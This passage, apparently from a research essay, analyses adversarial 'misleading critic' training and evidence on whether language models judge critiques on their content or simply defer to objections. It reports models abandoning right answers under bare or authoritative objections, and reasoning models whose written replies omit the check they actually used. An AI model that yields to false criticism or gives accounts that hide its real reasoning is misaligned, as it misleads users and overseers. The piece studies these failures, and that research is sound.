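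The starting odds of a mistake also matter. Wang and colleagues trained the solver on equal numbers of replies to helpful and misleading critics, so those odds are 1 in the training data. If a critic objected to every answer of a solver that gets 86.8% of GSM8K right, the starting odds should be about 0.15. A solver that had learned the even odds would overestimate the odds of a mistake more than sixfold.

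### When misleading critiques look like helpful ones

Both the style of a critique and its claims can be evidence. The likelihood ratio splits accordingly:

ratio for the text = ratio for the style × ratio for the claims, given that style

One of the first-round misleading critiques admitted there was no mistake. Suppose 30% of misleading critiques contain such an admission and only 1% of helpful ones do. An admission then divides the odds of a mistake by 30, and the solver can reject the critique without checking any mathematics. But such critiques seldom qualify for the misleading critic's training set, so the next version of the critic should write fewer of them. Once both critics make such admissions equally often, an admission no longer helps the solver tell their critiques apart.

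The misleading critic can also imitate the kinds of claim a helpful critic makes by quoting a particular line, proposing a formula and calculating a new result. But if every step of the solution is sound, the critic's claim of an error is false. That helps the solver only if it can detect this. If it accepts false claims as often as true ones, the ratio for the claims is also 1, and reading the critique more carefully won't help. In the charity example, the solver examined the critic's claim and still accepted it.

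Under the definition of a critique in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), each claim must come with a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction, that lets a verifier evaluate the claim. The verifier upholds the critique only if the witness passes a check within a fixed limit on effort.

To judge a critique, the solver therefore always has to check something itself, but the critique can greatly reduce how much it has to check.

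### Checking one step instead of the whole solution

A solver that rechecks each step correctly 95% of the time will recheck all ten steps of a solution correctly only about 60% of the time. If a critique names one step, the solver only has to check that step correctly. This advantage disappears when the mistake is not in any single step, such as when the whole approach is wrong.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives evidence that recognising a mistake can be easier than solving the problem in spite of it. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model continued from partway through 85 wrong solutions by a smaller Qwen model, all to problems the larger model could usually solve. The larger model succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch. When it started seven-eighths of the way through the wrong solution, it succeeded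 only 29% of the time, and half of its failures ended in the smaller model's wrong answer.

The researchers then asked the larger model to list the mistakes in the same partial solutions, without giving it the right answer. Another model, which had the answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed mistakes to be real. This share was about the same whether the larger model could recover from the partial solution 7% or 93% of the time. The larger model could recognise mistakes that it would otherwise have followed.

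The result is evidence for only some of the abilities a solver needs. All 85 solutions were wrong, so the experiment does not show how often the model would find fault with a correct solution. The researchers also did not measure how many mistakes the model missed. And the model was reviewing another model's work, with no critic's claims to accept or reject.

For training, the larger model wrote new critiques, this time with access to the right answer. The smaller model then saw the critique and the right answer, and rewrote its wrong solution from the last mistake onwards. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose to 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for the same kind of training without critiques. Replacing both the critique and the right answer with generic feedback lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so roughly two-thirds of the gain remained. The paper changes one component at a time,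 so the rewrite presumably still began at the mistake the critique had located. If so, much of the benefit may have come from knowing where to restart, and less from the critique's explanation.

A solver's written reply is poor evidence of which check it relied on. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models can recover from a mistake planted in their working and reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A solver that writes "the critic is valid" may likewise have found its mistake through a check that isn't in its reply.

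### Separating the objection from its content

A critique combines an objection ("you made a mistake") with a description of the mistake. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, separated the two on questions about cause and effect. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly because it mistook correlation for causation, and either told the model only that it was wrong or gave it a critique of its causal reasoning. Such a critique might point out that the model had overlooked a common cause of both variables.

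| Model | Repaired after being told it was wrong (%) | Repaired after a causal critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

The content of the critique clearly mattered for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2. Each model had the same wrong answers to reconsider and the same ability to check them in both conditions, so self-checking alone can't explain a difference of more than 50 points. This is the best evidence here that a model can use the content of a critique. But nobody had trained these models to judge critiques, so the result doesn't show that the Critic-Discernment Game teaches this skill.

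The other three models corrected about 90% of their mistakes after the bare objection, which may show compliance more than judgement. In a separate test, critiques with an authoritative tone hurt GPT-3.5 and a Gemini model more than they helped.

Chang and Geng attributed the flips to the statement that the answer was wrong, not to the content of the critique. In a small test on right answers, they left that statement out, and the models abandoned none of them. The test had only 20 such answers per model, so the true flip rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. In the Critic-Discernment Game, every critique includes the claim that it has found "the first mistake", so the solver never sees the content without the objection.

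*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared how much weight models give an objection without an argument with how much an ideal Bayesian observer would give it. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then was told what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that adviser was. With two options, opposing advice from an adviser of accuracy p should multiply the odds that the model's choice was wrong by p/(1 − p), which is 1 for an accuracy of 50% and about 2.3 for 70%.

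Google's Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice far too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. Even when the adviser had 50% accuracy, the model switched answers more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 77%. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 96%. Confidence of 96% means odds of 24 to 1 that the first answer is right, and opposing advice from that adviser should lower them only to about 10 to 1.

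Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on the model, which switched after opposing advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. A solver in the Critic-Discernment Game always sees its first solution, so both biases probably affect it.

Training could therefore improve a solver without teaching it to judge critiques or answers. It might only teach the solver to give objections less weight, which would reduce flips but also prevent some repairs.

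Kumaran and colleagues also showed self-checking on a very easy task, choosing the even number out of two. When they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one and presented it as the model's own, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. It was given no argument, so it must have checked the numbers again. Still, it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

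### What the training results favour

The single-critic versions of the Critic-Discernment Game did worse than the full game, but both were tested without a critic, so the results measure self-checking and can't show whether the solver learned to judge critiques. In Persuasion-Balanced Training, the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers alone predicted 95.9% of its decisions to switch or stay. This supports the self-checking explanation, although Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test whether the validity of the argument also mattered. The stock lines in ReCrit contain no argument, so the additional repairs that Xu and colleagues measured must have come from the model looking at the question again.

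This evidence makes self-checking the safer explanation for most of the gains. The Critic-Discernment Game's best result is harder to classify. The solver became better at judging a single marked step, which is the skill it would need to check a critic's claim that a step is wrong, but the test included no such claim and no argument for one.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

Consider two imaginary solvers. The self-checker ignores the critique and revises whenever its own check finds the answer wrong. The critique-checker examines only what the critique alleges, and revises if the allegation holds up. If both check perfectly, they behave as follows:

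| First answer | Comment | Occurs in the game? | Self-checker | Critique-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Valid criticism | Yes | Revises | Revises |
| Right, with sound working | False criticism | Yes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Wrong | False criticism of a sound step | Only by accident | Revises | Keeps |
| Wrong | Praise | No | Revises | Keeps |
| Right, with a flawed step | Valid criticism of that step | Only by accident | Keeps | Revises |

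The two solvers behave identically in the situations the game is designed to create. They differ in the last three rows, so an experiment has to include those cases to show which kind of solver training has produced.

An ideal solver would reject a false criticism of a wrong answer and still find the real mistake. The game's prompt makes this difficult because the solver must either reject the critique with a fixed sentence or accept it and revise. The experiment should have the solver state separately whether the critique is correct and what the final answer is.

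Experimenters could start with solutions in which people have labelled the faulty steps, or plant the mistakes themselves. They would then write critiques to a single pattern, naming either a faulty step or a sound one as the mistake, without giving the corrected answer. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of machine translation, demonstrates a way to control for style by rewriting feedback in a different tone or format while trying to preserve the score, the main issue and the main recommendation.

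Each wrong answer should also receive simpler messages, in separate conversations:

- a request to check the answer again
- a statement that the answer is wrong
- a pointer to the faulty step, with no explanation
- the full critique

The differences between these repair rates would show how much the solver gains from the objection, the location and the explanation.

The most informative number is the gap between how often the solver fixes its wrong answers after valid critiques and how often it fixes the same answers after false ones. Suppose these rates are 40% and 30% before training. If they rise to 60% and 50%, the solver has become better at finding its own mistakes, but the content of the critique matters no more than before. If they become 60% and 30%, the solver makes more use of valid critiques. The problems would have to be hard enough that the solver can't find most of its mistakes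 alone, or the gap would be small for any solver.

The experiment would need only about 175 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repair rates of 60% and 45%. The trained Llama gets about 240 of the MATH500 problems wrong.

### Parts of the experiment that already exist

No published study appears to have run the whole design, but several cover parts of it. ReCrit's random stock lines praise some wrong answers, but the published results do not show the replies to praise separately. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains a critic to help another model revise, examined 600 critiques that had led from a wrong answer to a right one, and found that 96.2% had correctly judged the first answer to be wrong. The remaining 23 or so had apparently misjudged it, yet the solver fixed the answer anyway. Because the sample contains only successful repairs, it does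 not show how often praise leaves a mistake in place.

In the Critic-Discernment Game, the helpful critic has to find the mistake itself, so it sometimes criticizes a wrong answer inaccurately by accident. In the earlier polynomial episode, the critique places the "first mistake" too late. The solver had already wrongly claimed that P(x) − x is zero at 1, 2, 4 and so on. Since P(1) = 0, the expression is −1 at x = 1. The solver accepted the critique, kept the faulty definition and arrived at the right total by luck. An experiment would have to create such cases deliberately and compare them with accurate criticism of the same solutions.

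That revised solution also illustrates the last row of the table. If the solver had written it as a first attempt, the game would have rewarded the solver for rejecting any true objection to its reasoning.

Examples of seriously flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer may be hard to collect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning traces that contained a mistake but ended in a right answer. In eight, the model made the mistake while exploring an idea or repaired it before concluding. Seven mistakes concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. Experimenters would probably have to plant such flaws. They could not grade the replies with a verifiable reward, because the answer is right both before and after a good correction, so someone would have to read the reasoning.
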